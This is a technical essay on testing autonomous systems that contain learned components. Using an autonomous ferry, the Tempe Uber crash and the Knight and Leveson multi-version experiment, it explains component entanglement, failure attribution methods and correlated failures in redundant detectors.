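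The team then gave each of the six situation factors five levels and made 25 runs with each of two cameras. The vessel failed in one run with the low-resolution camera and in seven with the high-resolution one. Testing only the seemingly better camera in good conditions would not have revealed this. The study did not look for the cause. Next, the team made eight-run designs around conditions where the experts were unsure what would happen. Around one of these points, the vessel with the high-resolution camera failed in six of eight runs.

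The whole study took 259 tests, whereas full factorials at every stage would have taken 52,315. Haugen and colleagues say that starting from the best conditions and changing one factor at a time would have found none of the failures. The results also showed the operators that, with the high-resolution camera, they could rely on the vessel out to 4 kilometres in some conditions but only 2 kilometres in others.

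The study is good evidence that designed experiments can find failures efficiently, but much weaker evidence about learned components, since it describes none. The researchers also expect their approach to suit systems that are not safety-critical, which would exclude a passenger ferry.

### How learned components break the assumptions

A factorial design estimates the effect of whatever changed between runs, which may not be the factor the tester meant to change. Porter and colleagues point out that the usual margins of error cover only imprecise measurement, so they do not account for this mismatch.

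A standard factorial design could miss the flaw in the car that found the edge of the road by the rise of the kerb. Suppose a tester tried the car in all eight combinations of rain, darkness and speed, on roads that all had kerbs. The three factors have no aliases, and the car passes every run. But the edge of the road and the rise in the ground always occur together, so they are also aliases, and the table of runs does not show this. Testers normally randomise the order of runs so that unlisted influences, such as warming during the day, do not coincide with one of the factors. Randomising the order does not help when a kerb is present in every run. To separate the two cues, the tester would need to include road edges without a rise and rises that are not road edges.

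In a similar example from the Department of Defense, a vehicle that had learned to recognise stop signs by their colour might brake for anything in the same shade of red.

Factorial designs also assume that behaviour changes smoothly between the test points. With two levels, the tester knows only the ends of each range and assumes a straight line between them. Adding runs at the centre of every range, as DOT&E describes, will show whether the response is curved, but it will not reveal a narrow region of failures elsewhere. Physical quantities such as drag seldom have such regions, but Sparrow and colleagues expect autonomous systems to respond to changes in their inputs in highly nonlinear ways.

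The search-and-rescue vessel had a patch of this kind even though it had no known learned component. With the low-resolution camera, one run in an eight-run design failed. The team made further runs around that point, changing all the situation factors together by smaller and smaller amounts. Every run succeeded when they changed each factor by 0.16% of its range, but every run failed at 0.08%, which for wind speed is 1.6 centimetres per second.

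Haugen and colleagues estimate a 0.8% to 1.6% chance of failure in the neighbourhood they searched by dividing the width of the patch by the width of the neighbourhood. This is right if the patch is a thin sheet spanning the neighbourhood. If the patch is equally narrow in all six directions, the chance is less than 2 in 100 billion, and a test would have been very unlikely to hit it unless there were a vast number of other such patches or the simulator had a quirk. Because the runs changed every factor at once, we cannot tell from them which explanation is correct. The researchers still judged the vessel robust with this camera and recommended no changes to it. An operator who had to show fewer than one failure in 1,000 crossings would need to know which explanation is correct.

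Sparsity of effects is also doubtful for learned components. In the four-run ferry example, both components have a main effect of zero, and only their interaction affects the outcome. Such cases are likely whenever engineers fit one part of a system to the output of another. Porter and colleagues note that neural networks can commonly approximate any function, so their construction does not limit them to main effects and two-way interactions.

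Haugen's team chose their designs expecting interaction effects among three or more factors to be insignificant. They later checked one of their eight-run designs against a full factorial of 64 runs in the same region and found higher-order interaction effects. The small design had still given a fair idea of how common failures were, with 6 out of 8 runs failing compared with 40 out of 64, but it could not identify all the combinations that caused them.

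Finally, the tester has to know the factors before the test. Porter and colleagues would draw up the list with experts on the task and experts on the machine. The task experts can name conditions that change the right decision, such as which vessel has right of way. The machine experts can name conditions that make the decision hard for the machine, such as a low sun shining into the camera. Even so, testers may discover some factors only through experiments.

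The list of factors can easily become too long for any design to cover. The Department of Defense names ten weather factors, in addition to terrain, bystanders and other vehicles. Thirty factors at two levels each give about a billion combinations, and 40 give about a trillion. For a learned detector, the list might also have to include things no sailor would think to mention, such as the colour of a hull or the texture of its wake. An unlisted factor that varies haphazardly during the test adds visible scatter to the results, but one that stays constant or changes along with a listed factor cannot be detected from them.

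### Finding out what drives a decision

To deal with these problems, Porter and colleagues propose studying how the machine makes decisions before designing the main test. They want testers to obtain a decision model, an account of what information drives the machine's choices and how. The testers then verify and validate the model by checking that it explains the machine's behaviour and still does so in realistic conditions.

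How a tester obtains the model depends on how engineers built the machine. If they wrote its rules by hand, the tester can read them. If it is a neural network, the tester has to infer the model from its behaviour, for example by measuring how much each part of an image contributes to the label the network assigns. Many machines combine the two. Nobody can read the network inside the ferry's detector, but the detector outputs a readable list of objects, so a tester can invent a list, feed it to the predictor and see which paths it predicts. The tester then joins the components into longer and longer chains, because parts that work separately may fail together.

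Before going further, the tester looks for obvious faults in how the machine makes decisions. If a car finds the edge of the road by its painted lines, an expert can see immediately that it will fail on gravel. This check takes little effort because showing that a method will fail requires much less evidence than showing that it will work.

If the model passes, the tester uses it to predict what the machine will do and tries to prove the predictions wrong. The best tests are those for which rival models predict different results. Two engineers might disagree, for example, about whether the ferry's detector recognises boats by their hulls or by their wakes.

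| Scene | Prediction if it uses hulls | Prediction if it uses wakes |
|---|---|---|
| Boat under way | Boat | Boat |
| Drifting boat | Boat | Nothing |
| Wake with no boat | Nothing | Boat |
| Empty water | Nothing | Nothing |

A drifting boat, which has a hull but no wake, might settle whether the learned component responds to the hull or the wake. Another hundred boats under way would not, because they all have both. The four scenes, which cover every combination of hull and wake being present or absent, form a full factorial design. Porter and colleagues want to keep these designs because an ordinary designed experiment can test for such a dependence once someone suspects the right factors.

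They advise testers to start in simulation and then run live trials, which check both the simulation and the decision model. A wrong prediction means the model needs revision, unless the cause was something like a broken sensor. After several rounds, the testers should know which factors to vary in the main test. The testers still have to run that test, because a model can accurately predict the behavior of an unsafe machine. For example, it might correctly predict that the ferry will fail to detect drifting boats.

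### What this costs for an opaque network

For a network that nobody can interpret, the procedure needs a great many realistic inputs, which developers also want for training. Porter and colleagues could only speculate about whether testers could reuse training data, and thought that doing so would at least require a huge relabelling effort.

Another drawback of recordings is that a machine cannot affect what they show. A drone that was unsure about an object could fly round it for a better view, but a recording always shows the same angle. Testers need an interactive simulation or live trials to learn how such a machine gathers information.

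A simulation is trustworthy only if it includes everything that affects the machine's decisions, and the testers do not yet know what that is. Some military testers have tried to avoid this problem by scanning an entire test range with lasers and reproducing all of it in simulation. That takes a great deal of work, the simulation may run slower than real time, and it still covers only the conditions on that range. Live trials avoid the problem but are expensive, and someone has to approve them as safe before anyone understands the machine.

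In 2020, methods for relating a network's internal activity to features of its surroundings were very laborious and had mixed success. In 2025, the Department of Defense still warned that directly evaluating a learned component's internal algorithm can be impossible.

Manufacturers can make the problem worse. The military programmes that Porter and colleagues had dealt with refused to tell testers how their systems made decisions or to let them attach instruments to find out. Testers therefore couldn't see how a system worked even though its developer understood it well. The researchers recommend that the Pentagon obtain rights to the decision software and its data. A ferry operator would be wise to include the same rights in the purchase contract.

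### The dispute over designed experiments

Two years before this roadmap, Sparrow and colleagues concluded that the possible states of an autonomous system were too complex and nonlinear for design of experiments to guarantee adequate coverage. They put more hope in searching efficiently for problem areas and in recording the machine's internal decisions. Porter and colleagues wanted to adapt test strategies so that testers could keep using designed experiments "rather than abandon them entirely". Sparrow and his co-author John Biddle sat on the committee that reviewed the roadmap, so the two groups knew each other's arguments.

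The Department of Defense is more enthusiastic. Its 2025 guidebook groups design of experiments with other statistical techniques, treats the group as one of three overarching methods for all autonomous systems, and says Pentagon regulations require these techniques. It calls coverage the most important problem they can address. Yet it omits them from the ten methods it recommends for black-box components and from those for systems that keep learning in service. The guidebook gives no reason, but the omission fits the argument that a tester must understand what drives a machine's decisions before a designed experiment can be informative.

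The disagreement is partly about the word "guarantee". Sparrow and colleagues are right that a factorial design cannot guarantee coverage, since 16 runs can cover only 16 combinations, but this is no reason to stop using it to estimate effects, which is its purpose. Testers who mainly want coverage can use covering arrays, which include every pair of settings in few runs but do not estimate effects.

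Their point about nonlinearity is more serious because it casts doubt on the estimates. The roadmap's answer depends on obtaining a good decision model, which so far is much easier for a readable program than for a large network. The roadmap also left open which designs are best for testing a decision model and how to screen factors that have categories instead of numerical values, such as types of boat.

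The ferry's operator can reasonably use a factorial design to study how wind and current affect the steering, because engineers understand the causes. The operator would do better to treat the same design's results for the detector as a hypothesis. DOT&E advises testers who tailor a design to a particular model to add test points in case the model is wrong. The operator could do this by reserving some crossings for combinations that the design left out, predicting their results in advance, and investigating any large error before relying on the estimates.

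## Why learned components cannot be isolated by varying one at a time

Suppose the operator wants to replace the ferry's detector with a newer version. The usual way to judge a new part is to change only that part, repeat the trials and attribute any difference to it. This works for a pump, because any pump that delivers the specified flow at the specified pressure does the same job. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) points out that learned components rarely behave like interchangeable parts, because they have no explicit specification of what they do.

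Components are entangled when changing one alters how the others behave or what their test results mean. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) gave an early account of this problem in machine learning. In a model that combines many input signals, a change in the typical values of one signal may change how the model uses all the others, so no input is really independent. Sculley and colleagues called this principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and applied it to training settings and the choice of data as well as to inputs.

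### How components become entangled

The simplest way learned components interact is that one component's errors become another's inputs. If the ferry's detector loses a yacht for three seconds and then lists it as a new object, the predictor has no past positions from which to work out where the yacht is going. Engineers who tested the predictor only on clean, complete lists would not have seen how it handles this. A new detector will also produce different lists from the same test images, so the predictor's old score will no longer apply.

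Engineers can also tune one component to another's faults without knowing it. Suppose the old detector reports every boat as 10 metres closer than it is. The engineers adjust the planner until the ferry passes other boats at a comfortable distance, and 10 metres of that distance comes from the detector's error. They never recorded this extra margin, so they don't notice when a new detector that reports distances correctly removes it.

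Learned software can depend on hardware in the same way. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (Foster, Hierons and colleagues, 2025) tested driving software in CARLA, a driving simulator. Two of the programs had learned to drive in a Lincoln saloon, and both committed more or worse infractions in a BMW Isetta, a much smaller car. On a scale where 1 means no infraction and 0.5 means hitting a pedestrian, their average score fell by about 0.11.

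Porter and colleagues warn that tuning a whole system to one particular sensor can raise its test scores but make the sensor harder to replace. They want testers to swap sensors and measure how much performance drops and how much time, data and computing the system needs to recover. Two competing ferries might score equally well today, even though one of them would need months of retraining if its camera were changed.

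The ferry's actions also affect what it senses next. At twice the distance, a kayak covers a quarter as many pixels in the camera image. A new planner that stays further from moored boats will therefore give the detector smaller images of anything moving among them. The detector may then miss more kayaks, although nobody has changed it.

Finally, engineers may train several components together as one network, adjusting them all to improve the final choice of heading and speed. The numbers passed between components then only have to be useful to the later components. The first component may no longer produce a list of boats, in which case a tester has no correct answer to compare its output with. The tester also cannot combine the first component from one version with the rest of another, because the two versions may represent the same scene differently.

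Separate training avoids this, and Wu and colleagues explain that large systems often have no alternative because an outside supplier may own some of the components and teams may update others on different schedules. Joint training can sometimes resolve a conflict between two components, but it does not help much when several later components need different outputs from the same earlier one.

### A crossed test of detector and planner

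A crossed test tries every version of one component with every version of another. Suppose the operator stages crossings among crewed boats and counts a trial as a success if the ferry stays at least 60 metres from all of them. The success rates below are invented.

| | Old planner | New planner | Change due to new planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old detector | 90% | 91% | +1 point |
| New detector | 84% | 96% | +12 points |
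| Change due to new detector | −6 points | +5 points | |

A tester who started from the old system and changed one component at a time would see only three of the four combinations. The new detector alone lowers the success rate by 6 points and the new planner alone raises it by 1, so the tester would expect the two together to succeed 85% of the time, but they actually succeed 96% of the time. The tester would reject the new detector and never try the best combination. The tester might well reject the new planner too, because confirming a gain of 1 point would take about 13,500 trials of each planner.

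The hidden 10-metre margin could produce this pattern. The old planner passes too close to other boats once the new detector reports their distances correctly. The engineers tuned the new planner to accurate distances, so it leaves more room. With the old detector, it leaves too much room and sometimes swings wide of one boat into the path of another.

The new detector's average effect across the two planners is (−6 + 5) / 2, or −0.5 points. No ferry would show this effect, because the detector makes the ferry 6 points worse with one planner and 5 points better with the other. The interaction effect is the difference between those two figures, 5 − (−6), or 11 points.

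The number of trials needed to detect it depends on the success rate p in each of the four cells:

n per cell = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (sum of p(1 − p) over the four cells) / 0.11²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists (its power). The sum is 0.345, so the operator needs about 220 trials in each cell, or nearly 900 in all. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many trials.

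Even 220 trials per cell would measure the interaction effect only to within about 8 points either way. Confirming with the same power that the new detector harms the old planner would take about 490 trials per cell, and confirming that it helps the new planner would take about 380.

Near misses are far rarer than passes within 60 metres. If they followed the same pattern at a hundredth of the rate, the operator would need about 25,000 crossings per cell. At 40 crossings a day, the whole test would take nearly seven years. The operator therefore has to run the crossed test on a more common event.

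The operator should run all four combinations each day in random order, or test them in a simulator with the same boats on the same courses, so that the effects of weather are not confused with those of the software. The result applies only to the predictor used in the trials.

### Improvements that make the whole system worse

Wu and colleagues define a self-defeating improvement as a change that makes a component better on its own test but makes a later component worse, even after engineers have retrained the later one. The ferry's old planner did not have the benefit of retraining, so its 6-point loss is a milder problem. To explain how retraining can fail, the researchers divide the later component's avoidable error into three parts:

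avoidable error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

Upstream error is the error that remains even with the best possible later component, because the earlier component has discarded or distorted information the later one needed. For example, engineers might improve a network's ability to tell cats from dogs by making its internal descriptions of all dogs more alike. A later component that has to identify dog breeds would then do worse.

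Approximation error arises when the later component is too simple to use what it receives. If it can separate two groups only with a straight line, it may do worse when more accurate inputs make the boundary between the groups more curved. Estimation error arises when the later component could learn the right pattern but has too few training examples to find it. Improving the earlier component can make the pattern more complicated, so that more examples are needed to learn it.

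When a component takes input from two sources, the best version of one source depends on the other. The sources may make opposite errors that the component has learned to combine into a correct answer. Correcting one source then removes information the component was using, which can make its output worse.

The researchers found self-defeating improvements in a system that detects cars and pedestrians with a pair of cameras. The first model estimates disparity, which is how far each point shifts between the left and right images. The system converts disparity to distance and passes the result to a detector. They compared two disparity models, using two detector designs for each kind of object, and also tested the detectors with perfect distances. The scores are average precision out of 100, which rewards a detector for finding real objects without reporting false ones.

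| Task and detector | Original model | Improved model | Perfect distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 | 68.1 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 | 55.5 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 | 55.2 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 | 62.2 |

The improved model reduced the average disparity error from 1.28 to 1.21, yet three of the four detection scores fell. The table gives no margins of error, so the losses of about one point for cars could be partly due to chance. The loss of nearly 7 points for pedestrians is harder to attribute to chance.

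Geometry explains the result for cars. Distance is a constant divided by disparity, so the same disparity error causes a distance error four times as large at 40 metres as at 20. The improved model's error fell from 1.32 to 1.21 within 20 metres but rose from about 1.1 to 1.2 beyond that. Most of the cars were far away, so detecting them did not depend on the close-range accuracy that improved the disparity score.

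This cannot explain the result for pedestrians, because the team scored only those within 20 metres. But they had trained the pedestrian detectors on people at every distance, and the data for distant people had become noisier. When they retrained the detectors on nearby pedestrians alone, the improved model raised both detectors' scores, from 30.5 to 34.2 and from 44.1 to 46.1. However, Point-RCNN's 34.2 is no better than the 34.4 it scored before any changes.

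A more recent case shows that checking each change separately can miss problems the changes cause together. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a system that detects faked medical images and keeps improving itself after deployment. In one configuration, it accepted seven individually safe changes in a single round. Together, they reversed its balance between false alarms and missed fakes. It then recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes, and ten further rounds did not correct the problem.

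Seven changes form 21 pairs and 128 combinations, so testing each change separately leaves nearly all the combinations untested. Porter and colleagues recommend repeating old tests after an upgrade, with more repetition for systems whose behaviour depends on delicate relations between components. They saw no way to do this thoroughly, cheaply and quickly.

### The crash in Tempe

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber vehicle killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Sparrow and colleagues could only speculate about whether perception, prediction or reliance on the safety driver was at fault. The National Transportation Safety Board found elements of all three in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), adopted twenty months after the crash.

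The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to NTSB findings quoted in *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* (Bus & Motorcoach News). At 40 miles an hour, a car travels about 100 metres in 5.6 seconds. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that the system reclassified her several times.

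*Blind Spot*, an account published by DeepLearning.AI, explains why the changing labels mattered. The system restarted its tracking each time it changed the label, so it did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path. The last seconds went as follows:

| Time before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Detected an object |
| 1.5 seconds | Planned to swerve round what it treated as a stationary obstacle |
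| A few milliseconds later | Identified a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped the plan |
| 0.2 seconds | Alerted the safety driver that it had begun a controlled slowdown |

Uber's developers had disabled the emergency steering and braking because they behaved erratically. The safety driver had been watching a video.

A tester who measured only obstacle detection would have recorded a success, because the car detected the pedestrian with seconds to spare. But the system kept changing her label, and each time it restarted tracking and discarded her earlier positions. Either behaviour might have done little harm without the other, but together they left the predictor with no movement to project forward. The planner then chose a manoeuvre that was reasonable for a stationary obstacle, although she was moving.

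Uber later made extensive changes to the software and told the NTSB that the new version would have identified her and started braking more than four seconds before impact, Fortune (2019) reported. Even if the company's claim about its own product is right, it does not establish which of the changes would have saved her.

### Recording what happens inside the machine

To reconstruct this sequence, investigators needed to know what labels and plans the software had produced, as well as how the car had moved. Haugh and colleagues use the term "cognitive instrumentation" for any measurement of the internal states of the software that makes a machine autonomous. On the ferry, this would include the detector's lists, the predicted paths with their probabilities, and the planner's choices, all with exact times.

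Porter and colleagues argue that the machine has to make these recordings itself. An observer might describe two crossings as "light rain, one yacht", but the images could differ in thousands of details that affect the detector. They also want recordings of successes, because a machine can succeed by luck. Early in testing, when nobody knows which measurements matter, the tester may have to keep all of them. The records also need protection, since an intruder might use them to work out how the machine makes decisions, or alter them and corrupt later training.

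The easiest points to record are those where one component passes readable output to another. In a single large network, it may be unclear which internal numbers to keep. Haugh and colleagues add that measurements alone do not explain behaviour. A complete record is usually too complicated to understand, and a small selection may leave out too much to explain what happened. Some researchers are designing machines that output explanations of their own behaviour, but testers would still need internal measurements to check whether those explanations were true.

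To interpret the ferry's recordings, the tester also needs to know which errors disrupt the later components. Sparrow and colleagues recommend finding this out before testing whether the earlier components make those errors. Labelling a tug as a fishing boat may not affect the ferry's course, but if the label changes from tug to buoy and back again, each change could restart the tug's track, as happened in Tempe.

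### Assigning a failure to a component

Failure attribution means working out which component or combination of components caused a failure. Four methods for doing this need different evidence and can mislead in different ways.

| Method | What it needs | When it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Swap in a perfect component | Correct output for that component throughout the trial | Other components depend on its errors |
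| Replay with one recorded state changed | Full recordings and components that can run separately | The change would have altered the machine's course |
| Shapley values | Results for every combination of versions | A component helps in one combination and harms in another |
| Causal estimation | Varied records and a correct diagram of causes | The diagram leaves out a route from cause to outcome |

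The operator could simulate a perfect detector by putting satellite receivers on the staged boats and sending their true positions to the predictor. Wu and colleagues did something similar with perfect distances, which raised the Point-RCNN score for cars from 39.9 to 68.1. This suggests that distance errors had lowered the score by about 28 points. Yet when they improved the disparity model, the score fell. The gain from a perfect component may therefore be a poor guide to the gain from the next upgrade.

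Any one of several swaps may also prevent the same failure. In Tempe, steady labels, uninterrupted tracking or working emergency brakes might each have saved the pedestrian. A tester who tried these one at a time could blame the whole crash on each of three components, so shares of blame from such tests can add up to more than 100%.

Replay takes less equipment if the recordings already exist. Porter and colleagues suggest working backwards through the stages while varying the recorded data. If the ferry had passed too close to a yacht, the tester could give the yacht one steady label in the recorded lists and rerun the predictor. A correct predicted path would indicate that the changing labels had caused the wrong prediction.

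The tester could then pass the new path to the planner, but the recording would soon stop being valid. At 5 metres a second, a ferry that turned 20 degrees off its recorded course would be 17 metres to one side of it after 10 seconds. The camera would have had a different view from there, and the yacht's skipper might have steered differently, so the tester would need an interactive simulation to continue the test.

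Failures are hard to replay in systems of several language-model agents, which are programs that work on a task by exchanging written messages. The messages are easy to record and read, but the agents may reply differently each time. Suppose a team of agents has failed a task, and that rerunning the unaltered conversation from a certain message would succeed 30% of the time. If an investigator corrects that message and the next run succeeds, this is weak evidence that the message caused the failure. Ten reruns would be more informative. The chance of six or more successes would be only about 5% with the unaltered conversation, but about 97% with a correction that raised the success rate to 80%.

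Shapley values come from game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them to divide a group's winnings among its members. The tester adds the components in every possible order, notes how much each one changes the result when it arrives, and averages those changes. For the ferry's two upgrades there are two orders:

| Order of upgrades | Change due to detector | Change due to planner |
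|---|---|---|
| Detector, then planner | −6 | +12 |
| Planner, then detector | +5 | +1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.5 | +6.5 |

The two values add up to 6 points, the full gain from 90% to 96%, which makes them attractive for dividing credit between the components. But with only two components, they are just the average effects from the crossed test. An operator who took −0.5 to mean that the new detector was harmful might remove it, which would lower the success rate from 96% to 91%. Calculating the values for ten upgrades would also require results for 1,024 versions of the system.

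Causal estimation tries to get the answer from ordinary records, without controlled trials of every combination. The tester draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to whatever it may affect, then uses it to work out which other variables the analysis must account for. Foster and colleagues applied this method to four driving programs in the CARLA simulator. They used existing scenarios, 300 for one pair of programs and 132 for the other, with two cars and two versions of the simulator. They answered three different questions from the same kind of records.

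The researchers checked whether the simulator applied its published penalties correctly. It multiplies a car's driving score by 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, for example, but the score also depends on how much of the route the car drove outside its lane. When the researchers included this interaction, they recovered the exact value of every penalty they could test. When they left it out, they got 0.48 instead of 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.54 instead of 0.65 for hitting an object, both for the same program, so two correct penalties looked like faults. The researchers knew the scoring formula in advance, which isn't possible for a learned detector.

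Another question involved variables missing from the records. The team wanted to know whether a newer version of CARLA took more computer time to simulate each second of driving. Heavy traffic can lengthen both the simulated journey and the computer time, but the logs did not include the number of vehicles or pedestrians. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, which affects the suspected cause but has no other connection to the outcome. They chose the length of the route:

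effect of simulated time on computer time = (effect of route length on computer time) / (effect of route length on simulated time)

To check the answers, they obtained the missing traffic figures by modifying one system and inspecting the code of the other. Estimates that used those figures ranged from about 4 to 9 seconds of computer time per simulated second. The median error was 0.31 seconds with the instrumental variable, compared with 0.001 when they ignored the traffic.

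The instrument did worse than no correction because the traffic had caused almost no bias. In one of the two systems, the number of vehicles never varied. The study is therefore a weak test of whether the method can remove serious hidden bias. Foster and colleagues considered the errors too small to matter and pointed out that a tester without the missing figures could not know which estimate was closer.

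The instrument indicated that the new version was slower for all four programs. Under the estimates that used the traffic figures, one program passed because the margins of error for its two versions overlapped slightly. Treating any overlap as a pass is too lenient. A direct comparison of those two estimates also indicates a slowdown, so the disagreement comes more from the rule than from the instrument.

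Suppose a tester wants to know how much clearance the ferry loses for each extra metre of error in the detector's positions. Swell makes this hard to measure because it both blurs the images and pushes the ferry off course. The tester could instead switch at random between two levels of image compression. If the stronger level adds 2 metres to the average position error and reduces the closest passing distance by 3 metres (both figures are invented), the estimated loss is 1.5 metres of clearance per metre of error. Swell does not bias this estimate, because the compression level is chosen at random. But if stronger compression also delays the images, the planner will react late for a reason unrelated to position error, and the estimate will be wrong. The tester would have to measure the delay separately before trusting the result.

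## Estimating system reliability from component tests

Failure attribution works back from a system failure to a component. A tester can also work in the other direction and estimate the reliability of the whole system from separate tests of its components. This can avoid many trials of the whole system. The operator can run the ferry's detector on thousands of recorded scenes in an afternoon, whereas 3,000 crossings take 75 days.

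Suppose the operator fits a second detector, so that the ferry overlooks a vessel only if both detectors miss it. If each detector finds 299 vessels in a row, the zero-failure rule supports the claim that each misses fewer than 1 in 100. Multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 10,000 for both missing the same vessel. A direct test of that claim would take about 30,000 vessels, so the operator has replaced it with two tests of about 300 each. (The confidence that both limits hold is a little lower than 95%, but at least 90%.)

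The multiplication is valid only if the detectors miss vessels independently and the vessels in the tests resemble those in service.

### Components in a chain

If a system needs every component to work and the components fail independently, its reliability is the product of their reliabilities. For example, if the detector, predictor and planner each work on 99.9% of crossings, all three work on 0.999³, or about 99.7%, of crossings. Even if failures are correlated, the share of crossings with a failure cannot exceed the sum of the three failure rates, 0.3%, and it is lower when failures coincide.

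A component's measured failure rate can be too low if its test inputs are cleaner than the inputs it receives in service. Suppose, using invented figures, that engineers measured the predictor's 0.1% failure rate on clean lists of vessels. In service, the detector's labels flicker on 2% of crossings, which the engineers don't count as a detector failure, and the predictor fails on 5% of those crossings. Its true failure rate is then 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5%, or about 0.2%, twice the measured rate.

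Dong and colleagues treat the reliability of a learned component as a property of the component together with its operational distribution, which they call the operational profile. To decide how reliable each component has to be, they start from the safety target for the whole system and draw a fault tree, which breaks a system failure down into the component failures that could cause it. If any one of several failures is enough to cause the system failure, the analyst adds their probabilities. If the system fails only when several components fail together, the analyst multiplies the probabilities, provided the failures are independent.

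The ferry's operator can allow 10 near misses per 10,000 crossings. Suppose the operator allots 4 of these to overlooked vessels, and on each crossing the ferry would pass too close to two vessels if it failed to see them. The two detectors can then both miss at most 2 in 10,000 such vessels. If the detectors miss vessels independently, they both miss the same vessel 1 time in 10,000, so the design meets its target.

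### Two detectors that miss the same vessels

If each detector misses a share p of vessels and the correlation between their misses is r, the share that both miss is:

p² + r × p(1 − p)

With p at 1% and r at 0.1, this is 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.0099, or about 11 in 10,000.

| Correlation between misses | Vessels missed by both, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 51 |
| 1 | 100 |

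With a correlation of 0.1, the ferry would have about 22 near misses per 10,000 crossings from overlooked vessels alone, more than twice its allowance for all causes. Even a correlation of 0.01 would use up the whole margin.

This can happen even if the detectors share no fault. Suppose one vessel in ten appears in fog, and each detector misses 10% of vessels in fog and none in clear weather. Each then misses 1% overall. If their misses in fog are independent, both miss the same 1% of vessels in fog, which is 10 in 10,000 of all vessels. The added difficulty of fog alone produces a correlation of about 0.09 between their misses. A tester who knew that fog was the cause could calculate the rate at which both miss in each kind of weather, then average the rates, weighted by how common each kind is. This doesn't work if nobody thought to record the cause.

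The operator could show the same vessels to both detectors and count joint misses, but supporting a joint miss rate below 2 in 10,000 would take about 15,000 vessels without a joint miss, half as many as the direct test the operator hoped to avoid. For aircraft software, the required failure rates are so low that this kind of testing is infeasible. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such rates, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to justify it instead.

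### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Engineers once hoped that N-version programming would make software failures independent. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a voting program takes the majority answer. The idea came from hardware, where physical parts wear out independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that redundancy does not automatically bring the same benefit to software, which fails because of design faults.

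*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

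The programs were individually reliable. In a million test cases, six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight programs failed. One of the Virginia programs failed 323 times, and a program from Irvine failed in all of those cases. The Irvine program failed only 936 times in total, so if the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

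Based on the published counts, the average program failed in about 700 cases per million, and the average pair failed together in about 13. Redundancy was still a large improvement on a single program, but pairs failed together about 36 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Some of these shared faults came from the same geometry mistake. The programs had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson suggest that parts of a problem may be hard for everybody, and that compilers and tests may catch mistakes peculiar to one programmer more easily than common misconceptions. If so, debugging could make each program more reliable while leaving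 the shared faults in place.

Advocates of N-version programming disputed the study, and the researchers responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment was limited to one problem, the longest program had 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. But the most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the common mistakes. Knight and Leveson said that their result might not extend to other programs and that N-version programming could still work, but they suggested that designers of life-critical systems should put off using it until more evidence was available, and that any estimate of its reliability should allow for shared failures.

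### Machines that share training

A common-mode failure occurs when several components or machines fail together from a shared cause. Learned components can share many such causes. If engineers train two detectors on the same harbour photographs, and few of these show drifting boats, both detectors may miss such boats. Giving the detectors different network designs would not add the missing photographs. The detectors may also share wrong labels, a starting network that another company trained, or a camera with salt on its lens.

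The same problem affects fleets. Ten ferries with identical software will tend to make the same mistake in low evening sun. Their combined record covers more situations than one ferry's, but it is not evidence of how a ferry with differently trained software would perform.

Knight and Leveson studied human programmers, so the operator cannot use their figures to estimate how strongly the misses of two learned detectors are correlated. Their finding still puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims independence. The question is topical again for ordinary software because language models have made programs easier to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with generating many versions from one specification. Versions from a single model have a more obvious common source than the programs written by the 27 students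 in Knight and Leveson's study.

Designers can reduce the correlation between component failures by choosing components that fail under different conditions. Darkness impairs a camera but not a radar, so a camera detector is better paired with a radar detector than with a second camera detector. Knight and Leveson recommend doing as hardware engineers do, which is to search for common failure modes and change the design to remove them, rather than rely on chance to make the parts different.

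A system can also compare the outputs of two components. Knight and Leveson describe an Airbus A310 flap control system that disconnects if its two programs disagree, and Swedish railway software that turns the signals red when this happens. The ferry could likewise slow down whenever one detector reports a vessel and the other does not, but it would not slow down for a vessel that both had missed. Testers who save work by treating agreement between two programs as proof that both are right have the same problem, since they would record every joint miss as a success.

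### Testing in growing chains

In standard compositional verification, the tester tests each module and assumes that the system will work if the modules do. In what Porter and colleagues call cascading compositional verification, the tester starts with single modules and then builds longer chains from both ends.

| Step | Starting from the sensors | Starting from the action |
|---|---|---|
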